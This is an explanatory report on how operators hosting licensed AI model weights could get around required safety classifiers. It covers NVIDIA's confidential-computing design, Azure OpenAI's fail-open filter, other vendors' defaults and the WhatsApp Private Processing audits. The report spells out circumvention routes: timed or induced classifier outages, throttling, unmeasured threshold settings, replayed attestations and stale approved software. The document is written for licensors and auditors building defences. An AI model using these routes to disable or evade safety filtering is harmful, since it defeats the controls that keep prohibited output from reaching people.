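# How operators could strip or circumvent required safeguards around licensed model weights

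## How licensed model weights are run on another company's machines

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights can run the model without outside control. Developers of commercial models have therefore tended to keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Every request then reaches the developer first, who can check, log or refuse it.

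Some developers now also let their models run on another company's machines. The licensor owns the weights and sets the conditions for running them, and the operator runs the machines. A licence may require controls alongside the model, such as a usage limit, a log of requests, or a safety classifier, which is a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks prohibited ones. These controls are called required safeguards.

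On an ordinary server, the operator's administrators can read memory, copy files, change settings and stop programs. They could copy the weights, or keep the model running without the classifier. Chipmakers now sell hardware that hides the weights from those administrators. Most published work on that hardware concerns the privacy of users or the secrecy of weights, which are separate issues from whether the hardware can also hold an operator to a required safeguard.

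### Why a licensor lets its weights leave

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture for hosting proprietary models on customers' premises describes most AI use today as a compromise. When a customer uses a model through an API, the licensor keeps the model secret, but the customer has to send its data out. Open weights, which anyone can download, let the customer keep its data in-house, but the licensor gives up control of the model. NVIDIA offers confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it, as a way to protect both parties.

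Cost also motivates customers. NVIDIA mentions less dependence on metered API use and more predictable bills, and Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* likewise advertises models that customers can use without moving data to the cloud or paying by the token. Licensors can reach more customers this way, because a bank or hospital that will not send its records to an outside API may still license a model that runs on its own machines.

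*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an unusually specific example of the terms a licensor might want. Describing its contract with the US military, OpenAI said it would deploy only through the cloud, keep full discretion over its safety controls, and continue "running and updating classifiers" itself. It would not supply models with the guardrails off, or put any model on devices in the field. By contrast, OpenAI said, other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

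That arrangement works because OpenAI runs the classifiers. A licensor that ships its weights to an operator gives up that control and needs a substitute. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) suggests a system that would force every run of the model through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, and use the hardware to prove that it had done so.

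### Two current deployments

At Dell's annual conference in May 2026, NVIDIA announced that the AI developer SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to the Dell AI Factory, a line of servers and software that customers install on their own premises. Confidential computing would protect the weights and the customer's data. NVIDIA now lists the arrangement as a customer case that runs on its Blackwell generation of graphics processors (GPUs). Neither Dell nor NVIDIA mentions a safety classifier or any other control on use when describing what SpaceXAI provides.

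Apple's arrangement has a different purpose and much tighter controls. Private Cloud Compute is the server system that handles Apple's AI features when a phone or laptop cannot. In June 2026 Apple extended it from its own data centres to Google Cloud, so Google now operates machines that run Apple's software. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of that software, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The aim is to keep users' data private, and Apple makes no claim about safety classifiers.

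Apple also does not rely on confidential computing alone. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect every component, including the operator's host software. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware in the fleet, and for the components most useful for an attacker to compromise, it requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an open-source host stack that Google and Apple engineered for this inspection. Apple's deployment shows what is possible, but it is unlikely to be typical because few licensors will have Apple's bargaining power over an operator.

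*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, found that two mainstream cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, do not offer customers hardware-protected inference through their APIs, although both companies sell the underlying technology for other purposes.

### What the hardware provides

The basic component is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Gloria Z explains that in the common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that no software on the machine can read. The operator's software still allocates memory and disk space but can read only ciphertext. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual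 machine, including its operating system, that runs inside a TEE, so ordinary software needs little change to run in it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

Large models also need GPUs, and NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that this protection depends on a CVM on the CPU beside the GPU. A licensor therefore has to check both the CPU and the GPU.

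Secrecy is of little use if the licensor can't tell what is running inside the TEE. Measurement and attestation let the licensor check. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into a TEE, and it changes if they do. Attestation is a hardware-signed report of the TEE's measurement and state, which a remote party can verify. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the signing key for its GPUs is fused into the chip at manufacture and never exposed to software. An attestation is composite when one decision to trust relies on reports from several components, such as a CPU and a GPU.

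A matching measurement shows that the software is what the licensor expected, but not that it is good. Gloria Z points out that a user who has verified the code still has to work out whether it protects personal data or stores all of it. Similarly, a classifier can load exactly as approved and still miss half of what it should block.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

NVIDIA's reference architecture has one version for CVMs and another for clusters that use Kubernetes, a widely used system for scheduling software across many machines. NVIDIA describes the Kubernetes version in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, last updated on June 1, 2026. That version starts each workload inside its own small CVM, so the two versions follow nearly the same logic.

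NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* names four parties. The model provider is the licensor, and the platform operator is the operator. The enterprise data owner is the customer whose prompts the model answers, and may be the same company as the operator. A software provider supplies the confidential-computing layer. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds a key-release authority, which the licensor can run itself or contract out. This authority releases the key that decrypts the weights only after someone has checked the attestation against a policy.

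The table condenses the twelve steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* to eight.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Packaging | The licensor builds and signs the workload image (the software that will serve the model), encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. | Licensor |
| 2. Approved values | The software provider and the operator register reference values for the virtual machine, its runtime policy, the workload image and the GPU state. | Software provider and operator, under measurements the licensor defines |
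| 3. Preparation | The operator sets up the cluster and firmware and puts the GPUs in confidential mode. | Operator |
| 4. Launch | Kubernetes picks a machine, and the workload starts in a measured CVM. | Operator |
| 5. Evidence | Software inside the CVM gets a fresh random number from the verifier and collects evidence from the CPU, the GPU and the workload. | Approved software and the hardware |
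| 6. Comparison | The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values and the policy. | Key-release authority |
| 7. Key release | A key broker sends the decryption key into the CVM over a secure channel. | Key-release authority |
| 8. Serving | The workload decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept requests. | Licensor's software; the operator runs the network around it |

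Most of the protection comes from the comparison in step 6. The verifier rejects evidence if the firmware, virtual machine or runtime policy differs from the expected values, if someone has disabled a security feature, or if the GPU is in an unapproved state. The random number, or nonce, prevents anyone from recording a valid report and sending it again later.

In step 2, the operator helps register the values that will later decide whether its own machines pass. NVIDIA gives the licensor the right to define the approved measurements, but a licensor that leaves registration to others and never inspects the result lets the operator influence the standard its machines are checked against. In the CVM version, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the licensor load its keys and release policy into an on-premises key manager, which may be in the operator's own building. By default, NVIDIA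 keeps the key-release authority separate from the people who administer the cluster, and the whole scheme depends on that separation.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests after that. This opens a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a period in which something that has been checked can change before it is used. A model server may run for weeks relying on that startup check.

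Confidential computing slows the GPU only slightly. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, and its own tests on a large Qwen model show throughput falling by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load. Some of the software is less mature. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes two Kubernetes implementations, and in one of them the confidential GPU features were still a "Technology Preview" from Red Hat.

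NVIDIA also offers a third form, Confidential Bare Metal, in which the AI developer takes over a dedicated server and runs all the software on it. According to NVIDIA, this keeps the hardware owner outside the trust boundary but leaves the developer's own host software and administrators inside it. A licensor using this form is closer to OpenAI's position because it operates the safeguards itself. The arrangement does not suit a customer that wants to run the machines.

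### What the design promises and what it leaves out

Under NVIDIA's threat model, administrators with privileged access to the cluster, host, storage or network should not be able to see the weights, the keys or the working memory through normal platform control. They also should not be able to copy unencrypted weights from a disk or attach standard debugging tools to the workload.

The same document lists what falls outside the promise, and each exclusion has a consequence for safeguards that NVIDIA does not discuss:

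- **Side channels.** A side channel leaks information through timing, memory access, power use or similar effects, without any help from the program's output. If enough of the weights leaked this way, an attacker could rebuild the model and run it with no classifier beside it.
- **Physical attack.** NVIDIA expects the machines to stand in physically secure data centres. Where the operator is the party under suspicion, the person guarding the door and the possible attacker may work for the same company.
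- **Flawed inference code.** A bug in the approved software is still a bug after attestation. It might expose the weights, or let a crafted request skip a check.
- **A compromised attestation or key-release administrator.** Someone in that post could approve a workload that lacks the classifier, and every later check would pass.
- **Availability.** Here the operator stays trusted. It can delete the workload, cut off its network or decline to run it at all.

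NVIDIA also excludes malicious workload images from the model provider and prompt logging by the application. Both mainly concern the customer. NVIDIA also warns, in its general documentation for confidential containers, that settings passed to a workload by the cluster's management software are untrusted unless they are delivered as sealed secrets, which the attestation service releases. This warning matters a great deal for a classifier whose strictness is a setting.

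Availability is the easiest of these exclusions to underrate. It matters little for keeping weights secret, because a model that the operator has switched off leaks nothing, but it can be decisive for a safeguard. Stopping the entire service gains the operator nothing, but if it can stop the classifier alone and still get answers from the model, it can remove the safeguard without breaking any encryption.

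### Where a safety classifier fits

NVIDIA built this architecture to keep weights and data secret. NVIDIA's *Scope* puts "built-in authorization and guardrails" outside the design, and NVIDIA also excludes them from the CVM version. Even if a licensor followed every step in the table and received valid evidence from both processors before releasing the key, the model could run without a safety classifier while the architecture worked as designed.

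NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component with access to unencrypted prompts or responses to be inside the attested boundary. A safety classifier has to read prompts or responses, so if there is one, it must be inside. The rule does not require there to be a classifier.

NVIDIA assigns the gateway, prompt handling and user authorization to an application developer who works under the customer's data policy. This layer is a natural place for a content filter, but a filter there is the customer's software, and the licensor's release policy covers it only if the licensor has specified that it does.

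The licensor can address this by making the classifier part of the approved workload. If the measured image includes the classifier's code and weights, and the server software does not respond without the classifier, a version with the classifier removed produces a different measurement and receives no key. This is an inference from how the mechanism works, and NVIDIA does not describe this use of the architecture. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), an early study of the idea, uses attestation to show that a guardrail ran.

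Logging is harder because, under NVIDIA's design, the customer decides what the service logs and how long logs are kept, and the licensor sees prompts, outputs and telemetry only if the customer allows it. A licence that requires usage logs for the licensor conflicts with one of the design's selling points, so the parties have to negotiate an exception. Without one, the licensor can't watch what a classifier blocks, which is the simplest way to notice that it has stopped working.

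### Five conditions for a required safeguard

Encryption and attestation can support a required safeguard, but the safeguard holds only while five conditions are all true. Each of the later cases breaks one of these conditions. An auditor can also start with the conditions, since NVIDIA's own acceptance tests are for a design whose scope excludes guardrails.

1. **The safeguard runs.** A classifier that has crashed checks nothing. The service then either fails open, letting requests through without the check, or fails closed, refusing them. Because the operator controls availability, the licensor has to build the refusal into the measured workload and cannot leave it to the operator's good practice.

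2. **Its settings are the approved ones.** A classifier with its threshold set so high that it never blocks anything is still running. If the threshold comes from a file that the measurement does not cover, the attestation will look perfect.

3. **Every request passes through it.** One unfiltered route to the model is enough, whether it is a maintenance port, a second address on the internal network or a direct connection to the model server. Attesting the classifier and the model separately does not show that one stands in front of the other.

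4. **The evidence describes the machine in use.** A report is worth something only if it comes from the hardware that will hold the weights, and from its present state. Genuine evidence from a sound machine says nothing about the machine next to it.

5. **The weights exist nowhere else.** The other conditions all concern one running copy of the model. Someone with a second, unencrypted copy can run it with no safeguard at all, while the licensed machine goes on producing valid attestations.

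## A content filter that lets requests through when it is down: Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft screens the traffic with safety classifiers, but its documentation says that customers still get the model's answer when the classifiers are unavailable. This doesn't evade a licence, because Microsoft runs both the models and the filter on its own machines. But if an operator used the same design on its machines, it would break the first condition for a required safeguard, that the safeguard runs.

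### How the filter works

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI runs each prompt and each answer through classification models. The main ones check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade the text's severity in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Others give a yes-or-no result, for example on whether a prompt is a jailbreak, an attempt to get the model to break its rules. By default, the service blocks text graded medium or high and lets low-severity text through, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

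When the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's program receives an error instead of an answer. When it blocks an answer, the program receives a response with the text missing and a note that the filter stopped it. If the program streams answers, showing the text as the model writes it, the service sends the text in pieces until one fails the check.

Microsoft also monitors use of the service for signs that a customer is breaking its terms. The filter is therefore not its only protection.

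### When the filter does not respond

Microsoft writes that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has the usual success code, and the answer ends normally. The only sign that the filter did not run is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, but a program that doesn't check will show the answer like any other.

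An October 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes this behaviour in almost the same words, and the sentence was still in Microsoft's documentation in April 2026. Microsoft's newer overview, which calls the filters "guardrails", does not mention what happens when a classifier is unavailable. That omission is not evidence that the behaviour has changed, so a customer who needs to know has to test it.

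At least one developer has met the error in practice. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), posted on Microsoft's forum in January 2025, describes testing a custom list of blocked terms meant to catch a Cantonese expression for wrist-cutting that the standard filter missed. The list worked on prompts. For the model's answer, the service returned the "not filtered" error, although it had checked the prompt and graded it safe in every category. The answer was harmless because the model had taken the expression to mean clapping. Nobody in the thread established the cause of the error. The title describes the error as constant, which would suggest a bug or a configuration fault more than a brief outage, but the developer posted only one such response.

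That response had two fields with nearly identical names, one singular and one plural. The error was in the singular field, the one Microsoft named in 2024, and the plural field was empty. Microsoft now tells developers to check the plural field, so a program that followed the current advice would have missed the error.

### Why a provider would choose to fail open

Microsoft gives no reason for the choice in its overview, but one commercial reason is uptime. If the model and the filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a service that needs both is available about 99.8% of the time. Its expected downtime is about 17.5 hours a year, double the roughly 9 hours for the model alone. Cloudflare, which sells a gateway with similar checks, lets some requests through unevaluated when its classifier does not respond, and its *Usage considerations* gives availability as the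 reason.

Operators also care about speed. Cloudflare estimates that its classifier typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a developer toolkit, passes on users' advice to switch Azure's filter to a faster mode that checks text after sending it. A time limit on the filter also helps, because it keeps one slow check from delaying an answer indefinitely.

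Classifiers also block legitimate text, and Microsoft's troubleshooting advice covers these false alarms. A filter that fails closed also blocks requests when it is down, even though no classifier has judged the text. Customers already annoyed by false alarms are unlikely to welcome these additional refusals.

All of this assumes that failures are accidental. In an accidental outage, the requests that go through unchecked are a rough sample of ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless. The provider also wants to restore the filter and has other monitoring in the meantime. These assumptions are reasonable, though not perfect, for a company running its own service. Large requests can take longer to check, so a filter with a fixed time limit will miss some kinds of request more often than others.

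### What changes when the operator controls the filter

If a service receives 10 million requests a day and its filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a filter that fails open lets 10,000 requests a day pass unchecked. This example also assumes that one request in 10,000 is prohibited, or 1,000 a day, and that the filter would catch all of them when running. These figures are illustrative, and Microsoft's overview doesn't give a failure rate.

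| Filter unavailable | When the outage falls | Unchecked requests per day | Prohibited requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | At random | 10,000 | About 1 |
| 1% of the time | At random | 100,000 | About 10 |
| 0.1% of the time | When the operator chooses | 10,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| All the time | The operator keeps the filter off | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

A licensor should worry most about the third row. An outage of 0.1% lasts 86 seconds a day. If traffic is even, the service handles 10,000 requests in that time, ten times the number of prohibited requests. An operator that chose when the outage happened could have every prohibited request answered during it. The filter would still be available 99.9% of the time, so the operator would comply with a licence that sets only an uptime target for the filter.

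Trusted execution environments do not prevent this, because the operator still decides how much processor time, memory and network capacity each program gets. If the design includes a time limit, the operator only has to slow the classifier until its verdict arrives too late, which has the same effect as no verdict. Attestation still succeeds because the code and settings have not changed. If the time limit is a setting not covered by the attestation measurement, the operator could shorten it instead, which is the same kind of weakness as in the WhatsApp case below.

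Proving that an operator had switched off a safeguard this way would be hard, because a classifier deliberately given too few computing resources looks much like one on an overloaded machine.

### The authorised off-switch

Microsoft also lets Azure customers weaken the filter. Any customer can choose a low, medium or high threshold for each of the main categories, and can turn the jailbreak classifier off. A customer needs approval to turn the main categories off or to have the classifiers label text without blocking it. According to Microsoft, only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and it is not currently possible to become one.

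There are good reasons for such exemptions. A company that reviews violent posts, for example, may need a model that will read and describe them. But the approval only controls who may use the unfiltered state, and the software still contains both the filtered and unfiltered states.

This arrangement works on Azure because Microsoft enforces the approval on its own servers. If a licensor shipped software that could run with the filter on or off, the operator's machines would hold both modes, and the safeguard would be only as strong as the mechanism that selects between them. The licensor could instead build one version for ordinary operators, with a filter that can't be turned off, and another for approved operators. The two versions would have different measurements, so the licensor could release the key for the unfiltered version only to operators it had approved. It would then have to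 maintain and test both versions.

Auditors also need to know which setting takes precedence. On Azure, a request can name a filter configuration other than the one attached to the deployment, and the named configuration then applies to that request. In the newer system, a guardrail attached to an agent (a model set up to use tools) completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. An auditor who inspected only the model's settings could therefore approve a threshold that is not in use.

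The threshold labels also need checking. Microsoft describes "Low" as the least restrictive threshold, but it blocks the most because it flags everything from low severity upwards. Microsoft's older configuration guide correctly calls it the strictest.

### Defaults in other products

Google Cloud also lets requests through when Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses, is down. *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that Google's model platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not offered in the region. Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts or responses. Some configuration errors, such as missing permissions, still produce an error when Model Armor is in blocking mode.

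OpenAI's Guardrails library lets developers add checks to their own applications. In the default mode described in OpenAI's *Quickstart*, called "Fail-Safe", the application continues if a check fails to run. The library then reports that the check found no violation, the same result as for text that passed, whereas Azure returns an error object when its filter fails to run. Developers can turn on a stricter "Fail-Secure" mode, which raises an error if a check fails to run.

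When Cloudflare's classifier does not respond, Cloudflare blocks the request if the customer has set any harm category to block, and lets it through if the customer has asked only for a flag. A licensor could similarly fail closed for the most dangerous categories and accept some unchecked requests in the rest.

LiteLLM is a gateway that developers place between their applications and various models. When it uses a checking service from the security company Palo Alto Networks, it blocks requests by default if that service is unavailable. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists a default time limit of 10 seconds and a setting that changes the response to "allow". LiteLLM can also call Google's Model Armor, and by default it blocks a request if Model Armor has an error while scanning an attachment. Google's own integration of Model Armor fails open, while LiteLLM's fails closed, at least for attachments,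 so a licensor who knows only which classifier an operator uses can predict very little about what happens when it fails.

One product can have both defaults. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guardrails for AI systems, has a LiteLLM connection that by default blocks requests if Fiddler's service is unreachable, but lets them through if the service is reachable and one of its internal checks fails or times out. Each case has its own setting, so a customer who changed or tested only one could easily believe that both block requests.

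### Remedies and their costs

The direct remedy is to fail closed, which means that approved code in the measured workload withholds every answer that lacks a verdict from the classifier. In the example above, the service would refuse 10,000 requests a day instead of answering them unchecked. Spare capacity can reduce that number. Two copies of the classifier, each unavailable 0.1% of the time and failing independently, would both be down for about ten requests a day. Copies that share a power supply or a bug do not fail independently, so the real number would be higher. Failing closed also lets an outsider take down the whole service by overloading the classifier, and operators will reasonably object to that.

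A licensor can also run the classifier in the same process as the model, so that no network connection between them can fail and both stop if the process stops. The classifier then takes memory the model could use. Llama Guard 3 8B, the classifier Cloudflare uses, has 8 billion parameters, which occupy about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A crash in the classifier can also bring down the model. Each new version of the classifier changes the measurement, so the licensor has to approve the workload again.

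Sharing a process is not enough by itself. OpenAI's library handles errors inside the customer's own application, but by default it still continues when a check fails. The code also has to treat a missing verdict as a refusal and cover every route to the model, which a later case discusses.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode that holds back each section of an answer until the filter has checked it, and an asynchronous filter that sends text immediately and checks it afterwards. With the asynchronous filter, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the prohibited text, or roughly 170 words of English. Any customer can choose this mode without the special approval needed to turn the filter off. Microsoft promoted it for its speed, and recommends that applications redact or otherwise deal with text that the filter flags late.

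Redaction may be enough to spare a user an offensive passage, but it does nothing against an operator that wants the text and has already received it. A licensor therefore needs to keep the whole answer, or at least each section, inside the protected environment until the filter returns its verdict. This delays the response, though some of the delay is avoidable. In one mode, LiteLLM checks the prompt while the model is already processing it and withholds the response until the check is complete, which wastes some computation on prompts that turn out to be prohibited. Withholding the text does not help if the system releases it when a time limit expires.

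As a compromise, the workload could refuse requests after a set number have gone through unfiltered, say 1,000 a day instead of the 10,000 in the example. The operator could still use the whole allowance for prohibited requests, and in the example 1,000 is enough for all of them. Where a single answer could do serious harm, the only sensible cap is zero. The count also has to persist across restarts and cover every copy of the model. Otherwise the operator could get a new allowance by restarting the workload or running more copies. A central counter solves this but adds another service that can fail.

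Finally, the workload can alert the licensor when the classifier stops responding. An alert alone does not stop anything, and 86 seconds is very little time for a person to respond. The operator can also block the alert, because it has to travel over the operator's network. A safer design requires regular confirmation from the licensor and stops serving when none arrives. Many customers want to run models on their own premises to avoid such a connection, and some will refuse it. The reports could contain only counts of checked and unchecked requests, with no prompts or answers, which should make them easier to accept.

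Failing closed in measured code is the remedy a licence should require for serious harms. Spare classifiers make it practical, and alerts help the licensor find faults. Caps are suitable only where the licensor can tolerate some prohibited answers.

### How to test for it

An auditor can test a licensed workload by sending harmless prompts to a copy kept away from real users. Fiddler's two defaults show why simulating a single outage is not enough. The test should cover what happens when the classifier has stopped, when it is unreachable, when it returns an error and when it misses the time limit. In each case the model should return no answer.

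The auditor should repeat the test whenever the operator changes the software version. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept but silently ignore a setting for how to handle a failed check. An auditor who only inspected the configuration file would see the correct value and miss the fault.

*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, points out that an answer with no block signal does not show that screening ran. It recommends logging skipped and failed checks separately from clean results. An auditor can also compare the number of answers the model released with the number of verdicts the classifier issued on them. Every released answer should have a completed verdict on both the prompt and the whole output. The measured workload should sign these records and number them in sequence, so that the auditor can detect any that the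 operator has altered or removed.

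## Settings read after the attested measurement: the WhatsApp Private Processing audit

In the Azure case the filter did not run. A filter can also run with unapproved settings, which violates the second condition for a required safeguard. Attestation reveals a changed setting only if the measurement covers it. Security auditors who examined Meta's Private Processing in 2025 found that its measurement did not cover several inputs that could change what the software did.

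Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, on Meta's servers. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, and the system decrypts them only inside CVMs on AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs to run the models. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the user's phone checks the attestation before sending a request. The phone also compares the measurement with a log kept by an outside company, so that Meta cannot quietly run software it has not disclosed.

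The system exists to protect privacy, but its designers faced much the same threat as a licensor does, because Meta runs the machines and its own staff are among the people the system has to keep out. In a licensed deployment, the operator would be in Meta's position and the licensor's key-release authority would be in the phone's position.

### The two audits

Six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system in February 2025, with access to the source code and to working machines. The final report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, August 2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In April 2026, Trail of Bits explained the main findings to other developers in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

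Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each. Two of the partly resolved issues are high severity. In one, the attestation was not tied to known machines, which a later section covers. In the other, outsiders could not rebuild the CVM software from source code to check what was in it.

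A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its own review. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end.

Both audits were about privacy. The system included a model called Output Guard, which checked summaries against Meta's standards, but Hess and colleagues treated attempts to trick it with crafted messages as out of scope. Any conclusions here about safety classifiers are therefore inferences from the privacy findings.

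### Environment variables loaded after the measurement

When a CVM started, it read a disk image supplied by the host machine. The disk held settings, certificates and other files, including one that set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. The measurement did not cover the disk, and nothing checked its contents.

Some environment variables can make a program load extra code. Someone with access to the host could have set one to run their own code inside the CVM with full privileges, while phones still received a valid attestation. Hess and colleagues describe how such code could have copied users' messages out through the system's logs. In a licensed deployment, the same access would let an operator copy the decrypted weights or remove the classifier.

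Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, and each value is limited to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This prevents the code injection, but the same filter would do little to protect a classifier's settings, because a blocking threshold of 0.99 and the address of a different server both contain only permitted characters. To protect a safeguard, the check also has to test whether the setting itself is acceptable.

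### Hardware descriptions supplied by the host

An operating system learns what hardware it is running on from ACPI tables, which can include small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. In a virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. Meta's measurement did not include the tables.

A malicious host could therefore describe a nonexistent device and use it to read or change the CVM's memory, and the attestation would again have stayed valid. Hess and colleagues confirmed the memory access on a test machine by writing a harmless marker into memory that the host should not have been able to access.

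Meta's fix was a new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The measurement now includes a hash of the expected tables, and the bootloader checks the host's tables against it. According to the audit report, the measurement establishes only what the tables should be, so the bootloader has to catch any mismatch. That account is more detailed than Trail of Bits's later statement that any tampering would change the measurement. A licensor that relies on this design therefore needs to test that the approved bootloader rejects bad tables.

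The host also decides which virtual devices a CVM has. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the hypervisor could have given the CVM extra network interfaces through which private data could leave. Meta fixed this too. For a licensor, an extra network interface could be a route to the model that bypasses the classifier.

### Unverified patch levels

In AMD's design, a small security processor inside the chip measures the CVM and signs the attestation report. AMD updates the processor's firmware to fix security flaws, and the report includes the firmware's patch level. Phones checked that the reported level was high enough but did not verify that it was true.

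Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that Meta's software could have detected a false patch level by comparing the level in the attestation report with the level in AMD's certificate for the signing key, but it never compared them. The signing key depends on both a secret in the chip and the patch level, so firmware at an old level can't produce the key for a newer one. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could write any patch level into the report, but the certificate for the key would still state the old level.

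This flaw was more basic than the previous ones because compromised firmware could also sign a false measurement, so a report could list exactly the approved software while something else was running. But it was harder to exploit, since the attacker first had to take over the security processor. Trail of Bits points out that researchers have published attacks that extract keys from older versions of the firmware.

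Phones now check the certificate and reject anything below a minimum level written into WhatsApp. A licensor needs the same check in its key-release policy. The licensor also has to raise the minimum when AMD fixes a serious flaw, which will shut out operators that haven't updated their machines.

### Old reports and old software

Each CVM created a key for its encrypted connections, and the attestation report tied that key to the measured software. But the report contained nothing from the connecting phone, so the same report worked for any number of connections.

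An attacker who broke into a CVM once and extracted the key could keep using it with the old report, without the CVM or any protected hardware. Trail of Bits describes this as turning a single success into a permanent backdoor. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in every report, so that a report made for one connection fails on the next.

NVIDIA's key-release process already uses a random number in this way. Without one, an operator with a stolen key and an old report could obtain the decryption key for the weights on an unprotected machine.

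A new report can still describe old software. The log's signed confirmations, called transparency proofs, originally never expired, so Meta could have kept running a CVM version with a known flaw. Hess and colleagues rated this problem informational, while Bakos Lang and colleagues named it among their three most notable findings. A licensor has reason to take the second view, because an operator may prefer a weak classifier to the better one that replaced it, and the old version still has a genuine approval.

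Meta introduced expiry dates, initially three weeks for CVM software. *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a Meta white paper last revised in October 2026, also describes a list of revoked software. Meta publishes the list every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. A host that withheld new lists could probably keep using a revoked version for up to a day. In the earlier example of 1,000 prohibited requests a day, a defective classifier could let through up to 1,000 requests in that time, compared with 21,000 if the licensor had to wait three weeks for the version to expire.

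Expiry dates also depend on the clock, which a host normally supplies to its virtual machines. A host could therefore set the clock back to make an expired approval look current. According to Meta, the CVM now gets an authenticated time over the network when it starts, then counts forward with a hardware timer that the hypervisor cannot influence.

### What attestation covers

Attestation covers only what was measured, as it was at the time of measurement. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat everything else a TEE loads as potentially hostile.

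Requesting a new report does not necessarily reveal a changed setting, because AMD's processor measures the CVM at launch and later reports repeat that measurement. If an operator changes an unmeasured threshold on the tenth day, a report on the eleventh day will contain a new random number but the same measurement as on the first. The new report will show the change only if approved software inside the CVM hashes the current settings and includes the result.

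Meta now does something similar. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its startup options. Each layer then checks the next, up to the container that holds the application. For each connection, software in the CVM gathers the random number and the transparency proofs for everything it has loaded, including the models' instructions. The security processor then signs a hash of it all.

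Meta's loader copies the container from the host into the CVM before measuring it. If it measured the file while the host could still write to it, the host could swap the file between the check and the copy. The CVM also loads the container only once, and loading a different version requires a restart. Meta says it does this to close the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Some files, such as the revocation list, still have to change while the CVM runs. Meta keeps a channel to the host open for these files, and each one is checked before the CVM accepts it. An auditor should examine this channel closely, because it lets the host send new data to a CVM that has already passed attestation. The next section covers a separate problem, changes to the virtual machine's own attributes after attestation.

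### Three classifier settings, as an illustration

Suppose a licensed model server sends every answer to a classifier, which scores it from 0 for harmless to 1 for prohibited. The server needs three settings: the classifier's address, the score at which to block an answer, and what to do if no score arrives in time. The approved settings block answers at 0.5 and withhold any answer that isn't scored in time. The table shows what the licensor would see if the operator tried to change each setting. Neither audit examined such a deployment.

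| Setting | In the measured image | In a signed file checked at loading | In an unmeasured file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's address | A different measurement. The licensor withholds the key. | The approved measurement. The workload rejects any address the licensor has not signed. | A valid attestation, even if answers go to a substitute that approves everything. |
| Blocking threshold | A different measurement if the operator changes 0.5 to 0.99. | The approved measurement. The licensor cannot tell which signed threshold is in use unless the report includes the file's hash. | A valid attestation from a classifier that blocks almost nothing. |
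| Timeout behaviour | A different measurement if the operator changes "refuse" to "release". | The approved measurement. The workload rejects an unsigned change but may accept an old signed file that allowed release. | A valid attestation, while unchecked answers go out whenever the classifier is slow. |

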